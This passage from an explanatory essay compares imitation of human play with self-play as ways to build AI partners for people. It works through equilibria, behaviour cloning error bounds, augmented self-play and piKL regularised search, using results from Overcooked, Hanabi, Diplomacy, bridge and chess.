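# Imitating human play as a way to build AI that works well with people

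## Why playing with people differs from beating them

One way to build AI agents that work well with people is to train them to imitate human play. An agent here is a program that chooses actions in a setting such as a game, a road or a conversation. The designer collects records of what people did in that setting, trains the agent to choose as they did, and then pairs it with a person. Some researchers expect this to produce a good partner, because the agent would share people's habits of coordination and do what they expect. Others think an agent should do better than copy people, or that it doesn't need human records at all.

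The dispute is over whether making an agent human-like also makes it human-compatible. An agent is *human-like* if it chooses the actions a person would choose in the same situation. It is *human-compatible* if it achieves good joint results when its partner is a person. An agent can have either property without the other. A delivery robot that stops whenever someone approaches on a narrow pavement doesn't move like a pedestrian, yet people get past it without trouble. A faithful copy of a cook who forgets the soup on the stove is entirely human-like but a poor colleague. Researchers can measure human-likeness without running new games, by counting how often an agent's most likely move matches the recorded human one, but to measure compatibility they must observe the agent playing with a partner.

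### Policies, equilibria and conventions

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Part of a policy might be "when the soup is ready, fetch a dish nine times in ten and otherwise wait". The simplest way to get a policy from human records is *behaviour cloning*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes it as standard supervised learning from observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over every recorded situation s and the action a that the person took there. If people fetched a dish in 90 of 100 recorded cases of the same situation, the sum is smallest when π gives that action a probability of 0.9. The resulting policy is called a *clone*, and the calculation that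 produces it doesn't use the game's score.

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road. If both keep left, they pass safely and neither gains by swerving right, so keeping left is an equilibrium. Keeping right is another. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partners share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing David Lewis's 1969 analysis, contrasts driving on the right with eating and sleeping, which everybody does but not by convention. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) formally defines two conventions as incompatible if one player's policy from the first, paired with the other player's policy from the second, is not an equilibrium.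 Keeping left and keeping right are incompatible because if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, either would gain by switching.

In *self-play*, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. The method needs a simulator and a score, but no human data. Because the agent's partner learns the same habits, researchers can't tell from self-play scores whether the agent relies on a convention that outsiders do not share. They test for this with *cross-play*, in which they pair agents that were not trained together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) has a version of the road example in which robots trained by self-play settle at random on swerving left or right. These robots never collide with their training partners, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired.

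### Why self-play is enough against a single opponent

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and those programs remained strong against human opponents whose style they had never seen. The reason is the structure of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

When the first player uses policy x and the second uses y, the first receives a payoff of u(x, y) and the second receives −u(x, y), so the second player wants u to be small. If (x, y) is an equilibrium, the second player cannot push u below u(x, y) by changing policy. By playing x, the first player can therefore count on at least that much against anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced game, this means the player will not lose in expectation,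 whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent.

There may be several equilibria, and an agent trained alone has no way of knowing which one its opponent favours. In these games it does not matter. Let (a, b) be a second equilibrium. Since no player gains by deviating from either one,

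u(x, y) ≤ u(x, b) ≤ u(a, b) ≤ u(a, y) ≤ u(x, y).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every term in it is equal. The payoff is therefore the same when a player uses x from one equilibrium against an opponent who plays b from the other. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, call such equilibria interchangeable and conclude that finding any one of them is enough for a meaningful worst-case guarantee. Self-play finds one if it converges. The guarantee does not include taking full advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes, but an agent whose only goal is to win does not need that.

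### Why it is not enough with a partner

When both players receive the same payoff u, the definition of equilibrium is unchanged, but the partner now wants u to be large, so u(x, b) is at most u(x, y). A partner who departs from the expected policy can lower the payoff but cannot raise it, so the first inequality in the chain can fail. On the unmarked road, (left, left) and (right, right) are both safe, but a driver following one convention collides with a driver following the other.

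Carroll and colleagues illustrate the change with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, the person then moves left or right, and the game ends. The agent plans as a self-play agent would, assuming the person will reply perfectly.

In the competitive tree, the person's perfect reply is the one that leaves the agent with the least. If the agent goes right, that reply is left, which gives the agent 3. The agent expects less from the other branch, so it goes right. The person then mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7. The agent was wrong to expect perfect play, but it did better than it expected because the person made a mistake.

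In the common-payoff tree, a perfect reply is best for both players. The agent goes left because a good reply there would bring 8. The person errs again and goes left, and both get 1. That is the lowest payoff in the tree, so an agent that had foreseen the error would have done at least as well by going the other way. The person is no more careless here than in the competitive game, but here the agent's mistaken forecast hurts both players.

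Coordination can fail even when neither player makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without consulting each other, and earn a point only if they choose the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, both players can only guess, and they match one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1. Two strangers who think about it should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out, and guessing among the rest earns about 0.11 points on average. But an agent trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, can settle on one of the 1-point levers, earn the full point every time, and never learn that the choice was arbitrary. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, the self-play agents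 earned 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. They call the underlying problem *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner from the first game, with no practice together.

Self-play agents have done well in mixed teams with people in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues reasonably suggest that these teams may have succeeded because of the agents' individual ability rather than any coordination with the humans. This possibility makes a team's score a poor measure of how well its members work together, unless a strong player cannot do the task alone.

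### Three test games

Much of the evidence comes from three games, which differ in what the partners have to coordinate.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to compare self-play agents with agents trained on human data. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns the pair 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. In a layout called Counter Circuit, for instance, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them around it, but only if somebody is waiting on the other side.

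A low cross-play score in Overcooked often comes from agents reaching unfamiliar situations rather than from clashing conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately and found that on Counter Circuit they averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. They then retrained the agents in self-play, starting the practice games from positions that mixed pairs had reached. Cross-play rose to 140, even though no two different agents had trained together and so had no chance to agree on conventions. Much of the original shortfall had come from agents getting stuck when they met an unfamiliar arrangement of plates and onions. The remaining gap of 44 points between self-play and cross-play may partly reflect real disagreement about how to share the kitchen. An agent may need experience of the situations that people create, in addition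 to knowledge of their conventions.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. The group tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of a chosen colour or number in one teammate's hand. Three wrong plays end the game.

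There are too few hints to identify every card, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. Self-play agents do this too. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour. In over 80% of cases the partner's next action was to play that card. This code is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, but a person who hears "red" looks at the red cards instead. Other training runs produce other codes, and agents from different runs understand each other's hints no better than people do. Hu and colleagues describe one agent that named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" while its partner took the same hint as "play your second". Agents of that type averaged 23.97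 points when paired with their own copies and 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs.

People's hints also carry unspoken meaning. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the chance that each card played in 425 recorded games with human players would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than these calculations predicted. In simulated games between rule-based agents, the difference was −0.6 points, mostly because those agents played cards they already knew to be safe. The human games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. Part of the gap may not depend on conventions, since a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce one. Still, an agent that took these players' hints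 literally would miss much of what they meant.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 wins. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may hold, move, carry another unit over water, or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. Players need support from each other to make much progress. In the *no-press* variant they may not talk, so they have to offer and recognise cooperation through their moves.

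Diplomacy also shows how narrow the zero-sum guarantee is. The players' shares of the score always add up to the same total, so the game is formally zero-sum, but it has seven players, and the argument about interchangeable equilibria holds only for two. Bakhtin and colleagues report on DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it played 50 matches against six humans each and took an average share of 13%, slightly below the one-seventh that an average player gets. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. The margin of error on its share is about three percentage points, so DORA may have been an average player, but it was clearly not superhuman in the full game.

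### Five ways to build a partner

Some researchers train the agent to copy people's choices, so that it learns their conventions along with their moves. Others start from a copy and let the agent search for better moves while keeping it close to human play, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in Diplomacy. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020) did the same starting from a hand-coded bot with a human-like strategy. A third approach, used in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), keeps the model of human behaviour separate from the agent and uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to do as well as it can with the partners the model predicts. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues start from the person's goal, which the agent shares but has to infer from what the person does. Hu and colleagues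 use no human data, and change self-play so that the agent cannot benefit from arbitrary conventions that a stranger could not guess.

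## The case for copying human play

People seldom have to work out from nothing how to coordinate. Drivers in any one country already keep to the same side of the road, and experienced Hanabi players already agree on what many hints mean. An agent that joins them only has to find out which conventions they use, and it can do that by watching. The argument for imitation has three premises:

1. People who do a task together already share conventions.
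2. Records of their behaviour show which conventions those are.
3. People who meet an agent that follows their conventions can go on playing as they always have.

If all three hold, the agent should coordinate with a person about as well as another person would, from the first game and with no effort on the person's part.

A small calculation shows how much records of human play can help. Suppose a task involves ten independent conventions, each with two workable options, such as which side to pass on or who goes first through a doorway. Nothing in self-play favors either option, so the agent has a 1/2 chance of matching people on each convention and a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or 1 in 1,024, of matching them on all ten. Longer training doesn't help, because the agent already scores perfectly with copies of itself. If people never break the conventions, observing each one once is enough to learn all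 ten. If people follow each convention only nine times in ten, single observations give the right answer on all ten about 35% of the time, and taking the majority of three observations of each raises that to about 75%.

The example makes imitation look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out everything about the task except the conventions. An agent that sees one car keep left can learn which side to drive on, but not how to steer. The designer can either collect enough records to copy all of human play, or use a few records to pick the conventions and let the agent learn the rest in a simulator.

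### What a perfect copy guarantees, and what errors cost

Write J(π, ρ) for the average score when an agent with policy π plays with a partner whose policy is ρ, and write H for the policy that people use. A perfect clone C gives every action the same probability as H does, in every situation. If the clone's partner also plays H, then any given course of the game is exactly as likely as it would be with two people, so

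J(C, H) = J(H, H).

The clone gets the human-human score. This holds whether or not people play well, so a clone of mediocre players gets mediocre results.

Real clones make errors. Suppose that while play has stayed human-like, the clone has a chance of at most ε at each step of doing something the person would not have done. The chance that it has gone wrong at least once by step t is then at most εt. After an error, the game may be in a position that no record covers. Assume the worst, which is that the pair then loses everything it could have earned, up to one point per step, until the game ends. Over T steps the expected loss is at most

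ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the length of the game. With an ε of one in a thousand, a 100-step game loses at most about 5 of its 100 points, while a 400-step game can lose about 80 of its 400.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a quadratic bound of this kind on the loss in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it as an extra loss of at most T²ε in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their figure is about twice the sum above because their ε is an average over the whole game, so the errors could all come early. They also point to tasks in which the loss does grow this fast.

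The loss need not grow with the square of T in every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action loses at most u points before play recovers, the total loss is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. But this ε must be the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, which human recordings don't cover. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data by letting the clone play, asking an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adding the answers to the data and training again. It beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert available during training, which gives up much of the convenience of working from recordings.

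When an agent plays with a partner, recovery depends on both players. A cook in Overcooked can often step around an agent that has stopped in the wrong place. A Hanabi player who trusts a mistaken hint plays the wrong card, and in the usual online scoring the third such mistake reduces the score to zero. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained two clones on 101,096 two-player Hanabi games. When paired with copies of themselves, the clones averaged roughly 19 points out of 25, but one scored zero in 11% of games and the other in 18%. Mostly good games with a sizeable minority of collapses are what one would expect if the harm comes from occasional departures that the pair can't repair.

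The result was much worse with less data. Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a clone on only 1,858 games and paired it with *human proxies*, models trained on human data that stand in for people in tests. It averaged 2.12 points and scored nothing in more than half its games. Of the seven agents tested both with the proxies and on predicting people's moves in unseen games, the clone was the best predictor but the worst partner. A human partner might have rescued some of those games. Even so, the guarantee for a perfect clone is little reason to trust a clone that is only the best available predictor.

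### Using a few observations to steer self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a way to get the benefit of human conventions from far less data. Their method, *observationally augmented self-play*, trains agents together in a simulator and also rewards them for making the recorded actions probable. Each player i adjusts its policy to increase

V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s).

The first term is the player's expected score given the other players' current policies, π₋ᵢ. The sum is over that player's recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, as in behaviour cloning. The number λ sets how much the records count, and the experiments used λ = 1. Self-play teaches the agent how to do the task, and the records make it more likely to learn the convention that its future partners use.

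Training an agent to fit the records can create equilibria that the original game lacks. Lerer and Peysakhovich imagine five agents who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Without that training, the equilibria are all A and all B. If training forces one agent to choose A, there is a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B, since each of them matches three others and would match only one by switching. A designer can prevent this by shrinking λ, the weight on fitting the records, to zero during training. In the experiments, a fixed λ seemed to cause no problems.

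Their theorem concerns a simpler learning rule that avoids the side effect because it uses the records only to choose where learning starts. Two players take turns replacing their policy with a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against the partner's current one. The starting policies that lead to a convention A form A's *basin of attraction*. Before the turns begin, the learner takes a random policy and overwrites it with A's action in every recorded situation. The theorem states that overwriting never takes a starting policy out of A's basin, and that for at least one situation, recording it moves a policy from outside the basin into it.

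The main assumption is *strategic complements*, which means that when one player moves closer to A, the partner's best response does not move away from A. A player moves closer by switching to A's action in some situations and changing nothing else. Messaging apps have a similar property, since each friend who joins one gives the others more reason to use it. The theorem also assumes that the turn-taking always converges, that each convention prescribes a definite action, and that the recorded partners are at an equilibrium.

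For the first half of the theorem, suppose part of a start that already leads to A is replaced with A's actions. By strategic complements, the partner's best response is at least as close to A as before, and so is every later reply. The original sequence reaches A, so the new one must too. For the second half, suppose the actions of a policy outside the basin are changed to A's, one situation at a time. The last policy in the series is A, which lies inside the basin, so at least one change must move the policy into it. A record of that situation would have done the same. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the effect, but not how many records a designer needs or how much a typical one helps.

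### Three experiments with artificial partners

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran three experiments to test how much a few records of play help when the agents are neural networks. In the first, ten agents drive around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across twenty self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly among nine from the other. A new agent whose training included 20 observations of the group it would join, two for each driver, learned the correct side and scored nearly as well as agents that had trained together. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 observations did not learn to drive well.

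In the second experiment, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send any of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. Giving each landmark its own symbol allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 languages, so pairs that train separately almost never share one. A new speaker could learn its partner's language by cloning alone, since it has only three symbols to get right. A new listener also has to move to the landmark from any position, and clones trained on fewer than about a thousand observations failed badly at this, while augmented self-play did well with relatively few observations.

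The third is a version of the Stag Hunt, a standard game about taking a risk on a partner. Two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point. Stepping on the stag earns both agents 5 points if they do it together and nothing if one does it alone. Early in training, each agent's partner is bad at hunting, so both learn to gather plants. Agents trained with ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, and Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to produce a partner that hunted. Given a moderate number of observations of this hunter, agents trained with augmented self-play in the original game often learned to hunt too, and earned more than pairs of agents trained together in the usual way.

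In the traffic game, the two conventions were equally good, and the records only broke the tie. In the Stag Hunt, the records led the agent to a better convention that it would not have found by practising. If a human community has spent years finding a good but fragile way to cooperate, copying it may be worth more than the ten-convention calculation suggests.

All the partners in these experiments were fully trained artificial agents, so they were almost guaranteed to meet the equilibrium assumption. The experiments give good evidence that a few records can select a convention when a single settled one exists, but they were not designed to show whether people have such a convention.

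### What followed in language games and bridge

A successor, *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020), soon cut the number of observations further. It added recorded actions with no record of the situations behind them. The paper's example is a French driver in England, who can see that cars stay on the left without knowing what each driver is reacting to. A second network learns to distinguish the recorded actions from the agent's own, and training rewards the agent when the network mistakes one for the other. This pushes the agent to use each action about as often as the group does.

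The ten-convention example shows why this helps. There are 1,024 ways to choose between a first and a second option ten times. If the agent knows that the group takes the first option in nine cases, only 10 possibilities remain, and if the group takes it in five, 252 remain. Frequencies alone can't identify which of the ten cases is the exception, so the agent still needs some complete observations. Across three tasks with artificial partners, Tucker and colleagues found that for some amounts of data their agents did as well as earlier methods with twice as many complete observations. They also warn that too small a sample of actions can worsen results by limiting the agent to the few actions in it.

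Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested whether to use human data before or after self-play. They trained agents on a game in which a speaker describes a picture and a listener picks it out from ten. Agents did better when they learned from human captions before self-play than when they did so afterwards. A smaller experiment suggests that this is because agents that had learned some of a language's words from data made sensible guesses about the others during self-play, whereas agents that had first invented their own language used the data mainly to correct the words that appeared in it. Researchers who combined human data with self-play in later games mostly replaced the sum over recorded actions with a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from departing from a clone in any situation it meets.

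Researchers have also tested imitation in bridge, where people have devised elaborate codes for communicating with their partners. Partners take turns bidding before any cards are played, and they use low bids to tell each other about their cards. Some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on what their bids mean, and their systems are incompatible with one another. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Edward Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind began with a million deals played by WBridge5, a program that had won the world computer championship six times. WBridge5 bids by a standard American system popular with casual partners. The model they trained to imitate it predicted 93.9% of the program's bids correctly.

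They then measured each agent as a partner for WBridge5, in International Match Points (bridge's usual tournament scale) per deal. A second copy of WBridge5 counted as zero, so a perfect clone would also score zero. The actual clone scored −0.12, a small loss, perhaps because a bidding sequence is short and errors have little time to compound.

| Agent | With WBridge5 as partner | With its own copy as partner |
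|---|---|---|
| Clone | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Improved with the clone as assumed partner | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Improved with itself as assumed partner | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The improved agents searched for better bids, both in training and during play. When the search assumed that the partner would keep bidding like the clone, giving a bid a new meaning brought no benefit, because the simulated partner would still interpret it the old way. Agents that assumed a partner like themselves could drift from the clone's conventions. They became the strongest team but gave up most of the gain in playing with WBridge5. They still partnered it slightly better than the clone did, which the DeepMind team attributes to the good starting policy and cautious updates.

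In a small test with a human partner, one expert, who was also one of the researchers, played 32 deals with both programs, without knowing at the start of a deal which was which. The agent did better than WBridge5 by 0.97 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.76, so the true difference could easily be zero. The expert commented that the agent kept to the agreed system and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement, which is more informative about conventions than the score is.

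### Do people share one settled convention?

The two ways of using human data depend on the first premise to different degrees. A perfect clone reproduces the human-human score even if people are far from an equilibrium. Augmented self-play needs people to be near one, because the self-play term pulls the agent towards policies that are best responses to each other. If the real partner doesn't play such a policy, the agent has trained for the wrong kind of partner.

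People probably don't reach equilibria by reasoning alone. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) note in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that people in laboratory studies typically think one to three steps ahead about what others will do. But people can also reach an equilibrium by habit. Drivers, for example, don't have to deduce which side of the road to keep to. The premise that people play an equilibrium looks safe for drivers and members of a bridge club, but much weaker for two people trying a new kitchen game, whose habits may change from one round to the next.

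Experienced Hanabi players seem to have stable conventions. Fukushima and Puphal repeated the earlier comparison between failed plays and literal hints on a second, non-overlapping collection of human games. The gap was 27.6 percentage points, close to the 26.2 in the first collection, and it varied across kinds of situation in nearly the same way (correlation 0.97). Both collections come from the same community, which teaches its conventions, so the agreement shows that teaching works but doesn't show what untaught players do.

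Their results also give some of the best support for copying. One human convention uses a hint about one card to say something about a different card. Plays that followed such hints failed 61 points less often than the literal prediction when the hint named a colour, and 41 points less often when it named a number. None of the agents they examined, all trained without human data, showed reductions close to these. An agent is unlikely to pick up this convention without seeing people use it. However, these figures come from the first collection, where such plays are only about 4% of the total, or some 360 plays in 425 games. In the second they are about 2%, so a small data set would hold few examples. Recording each convention takes little data in the ten-convention example because every convention is equally easy to observe.

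A community can also have several conventions at once, and then even an exact copy of its overall behaviour can fail. Suppose the records pool driving from a country that keeps left and one that keeps right, in equal numbers and without country labels. Every recorded pair passed safely. A clone that matches the records perfectly keeps left half the time, so it collides with half the drivers it meets in either country. The equation J(C, H) = J(H, H) is still correct if H is a driver drawn afresh from the pool each time, but the recorded drivers met only drivers from their own country.

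An agent can sometimes tell from its partner's earlier moves which convention is in use, so the Hanabi proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built take the whole history of the game into account. The history doesn't help with the first move, and using it places greater demands on the data, since players on the website combine techniques from a large shared collection and vary them within a single game according to their strength. The bridge researchers avoided the problem by learning from a single program that used one system. They say their method needs data in which everyone uses the same conventions and doesn't directly apply to a group with diverse habits.

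### Do people treat a machine as one of themselves?

The clone's guarantee also requires the person to play H when the partner is a machine. If people are more cautious with a program, or stop reading meaning into what it does, copying how they play with each other won't prepare the agent for how they will play with it.

Fukushima and colleagues found that in Hanabi, people's plays with AI partners failed 16.4 percentage points less often than the literal hints predicted, compared with 26.2 points for human pairs. This gap is only weak evidence of a loss of shared meaning, because different people played in the two sets of games and two participants made more than half of the human plays with AI partners. Comparing the three AI partners is more useful. Two of them chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do in response. The cards people played had a similar risk of failure with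 all three, between 38% and 41% based on the literal hints. Those plays actually failed 14.4% of the time with the best partner and 34.4% with the agent that didn't consider the person's response.

People seem to have kept taking risks as if the hints meant something, even when the partner hadn't chosen them to convey anything. This gives the third premise some support, since it suggests that people interpret a machine's actions as they would any partner's. It also suggests that a machine that doesn't share this habit will do worse with people. However, none of the three agents was a clone, and a card game gives people little reason to test or exploit their partner.

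Where people do have such a reason, records of ordinary behaviour may not show what the agent needs to learn. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a coordinator that learns from an expert how to recommend actions to a group, as a navigation app does for drivers. It constructs a game in which the learner matches the expert exactly in every situation the expert's recommendations lead to, so the results are identical as long as everybody obeys. But if one participant disobeys, the group enters a situation that never occurs in the records, where the expert would have responded well and the learner may do anything. The participant's incentive to disobey can then exceed what it was under the expert by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game, even if the learner has unlimited records of the same kind.

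People rarely push into a queue, partly because the others would object, so a recording of an orderly queue contains hardly any of either behavior. A robot trained on it could stand in line well, but would have no example of what to do if somebody stepped in front of it. Once people noticed that it never objected, they would have a reason to treat it differently from everyone else in the queue.

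## Searching for better moves while staying close to human ones

An agent that only copies people repeats their mistakes, and it has little guidance in situations that its records of human play don't cover. It could do better by searching for moves that lead to good results, but then it may develop habits that people don't share. A compromise is to let the agent search but penalize it for choosing moves that people rarely make.

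The compromise assumes that correcting a blunder gains a lot, while switching from one workable convention to another gains little or nothing. The agent should therefore accept the penalty for departing from human play when correcting a blunder, but keep the conventions people use.

### The piKL rule

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a formula called piKL, which has three parts. The *anchor policy* τ is a clone of human play. The value Q(a) is the score the agent expects if it takes action a, given some assumption about how everyone will play afterwards. The *regularisation weight* λ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the anchor.

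The charge is λ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

It is zero when π and τ are identical, and it grows as π moves probability onto actions that τ makes rare. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ).

To find it, define a candidate policy π\*(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ log(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

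λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The agent has no influence over the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the best choice is π = π\*. In short,

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

The objective also equals the average of Q(a) + λ log τ(a), plus λ times the entropy of π, which measures how spread out the policy is. The log-probability the clone gives an action therefore acts as an extra reward, and the entropy term keeps the agent from putting all its probability on one action. If the clone gives an action zero probability, the log-probability is minus infinity, so the agent never plays that action, however good it is.

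Suppose people choose A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, and that A is worth 0 while B and C are each worth 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clone | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| piKL, λ = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| piKL, λ = 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.009 |

With the lower λ, the agent mostly stops choosing A, the popular mistake. But B stays 99 times as likely as C at every λ, because they are equally good and differ only in their probability under the anchor. If B and C were two conventions for doing the same thing, the agent would have corrected the mistake and kept the human convention.

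If C is worth 1.1 instead, the ratio of C's probability to B's becomes exp(0.1/λ)/99, which exceeds 1 when λ is below 0.1/log 99, or about 0.022. At λ = 0.01 the agent plays C more than 99% of the time, although people prefer B by 99 to 1. This is an improvement if the extra 0.1 is real and the partner can cope with C. But if the extra 0.1 comes from an error in the agent's estimate of Q, a low λ makes the agent abandon a human habit without gaining anything.

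The penalty λKL(π‖τ) limits how far the agent's policy π can move from the anchor policy τ. Playing τ itself incurs no penalty, so the agent never accepts a penalty larger than the score it gains by deviating. If the best and worst scores differ by D, then KL(π‖τ) is at most D/λ. This limit keeps the agent close to τ when λ is large but barely constrains it when λ is tiny.

### Whose reply does the value assume?

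The rule doesn't specify how the agent works out Q, which in a cooperative game depends on what the agent expects its partner to do. In the unmarked road example, suppose passing safely scores 1 point, a crash scores 0, and 90% of recorded drivers keep left. If the agent evaluates its choices against a driver from the records, keeping left is worth 0.9 and keeping right 0.1, so it favours the left at any λ.

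Suppose instead that the agent trains in self-play, so that both drivers use piKL with the same anchor and evaluate their choices against each other. If each keeps right with probability r, the rule requires

r/(1 − r) = (1/9)·exp((2r − 1)/λ).

When λ is above about 0.18, the only solution has both drivers mostly keeping left. Below that, there is also a stable solution in which both mostly keep right. At λ = 0.1, drivers in this second solution keep right more than 99.9% of the time, even though nine in ten people keep left. Each driver accepts the penalty for departing from human behaviour because keeping right is worthwhile when the other driver does too.

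A small penalty is therefore not enough to keep self-play to the human convention. The agent needs either a larger penalty or a more human-like model of its partner.

### Tree search has a built-in penalty

Strong chess and Go programs often use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which looks ahead by simulating many lines of play from the current position. At each position along a line, the search follows the move with the highest value of

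Q(a) + c·τ(a)·√N/(1 + n(a)).

Here N is the number of simulations that have already passed through the position, n(a) is the number that tried move a, and c is a constant. The policy τ is a prior guess about which moves are worth searching. Early in the search, the second term directs simulations towards moves that τ rates as more probable. The term shrinks for each move as the search tries it, so the choice of which moves to simulate depends increasingly on the measured values. When the search ends, the program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

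Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these frequencies approximate the policy that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π),

with λ shrinking roughly as c/√N. If τ is a clone of human players, ordinary tree search is already a way of improving on human play while paying to leave it. The weight is about c/7 after 50 simulations and c/71 after 5,000, so a long search with an unchanged c gradually loses its tie to human play.

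This KL divergence is KL(τ‖π), whereas piKL uses KL(π‖τ). KL(τ‖π) becomes infinite if the agent never plays a move that people sometimes play, while KL(π‖τ) becomes infinite if the agent sometimes plays a move that people never play. The solution also changes to π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the example with C worth 1.1 and λ = 0.25, piKL plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.14, 0.85 and 0.01. Reversing the order changes these to about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55. With the reversed penalty, C overtakes B once λ is below 0.36, compared with 0.022 under piKL, so it does much less to discourage a move that people hardly ever make.

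In practice, search narrows this gap, because it can't measure the value of a move it hasn't tried, and a short search seldom tries a move with a prior of one in a thousand. Jacob and colleagues found that, for their purposes, having a reasonable penalty mattered more than its exact form. Both orders are still in use. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a driving paper, puts the human policy first, while *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a chess paper, describes putting the agent's policy first as the usual way to keep it near a fixed reference.

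### Search makes clones of chess and Go players more accurate

Chess gives a reason to doubt that a model must become less human-like as it gets stronger, even though any improvement on human play is a departure from it. Maia is a family of chess models trained by behaviour cloning on Lichess games, with separate models for players of different ratings. According to Jacob and colleagues, the model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, except in the fastest games. People calculate ahead before they move, and a clone that picks moves without calculating ahead may not reproduce the moves people find that way.

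Jacob and colleagues added a tree search of 50 simulations to this model and to a model trained to imitate professional Go players. They measured how often the most likely move matched the one a person had played, and how the searching agent scored against the imitation model without search, counting a draw as half a win.

| Search constant c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against clone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against clone |
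|---|---|---|---|---|
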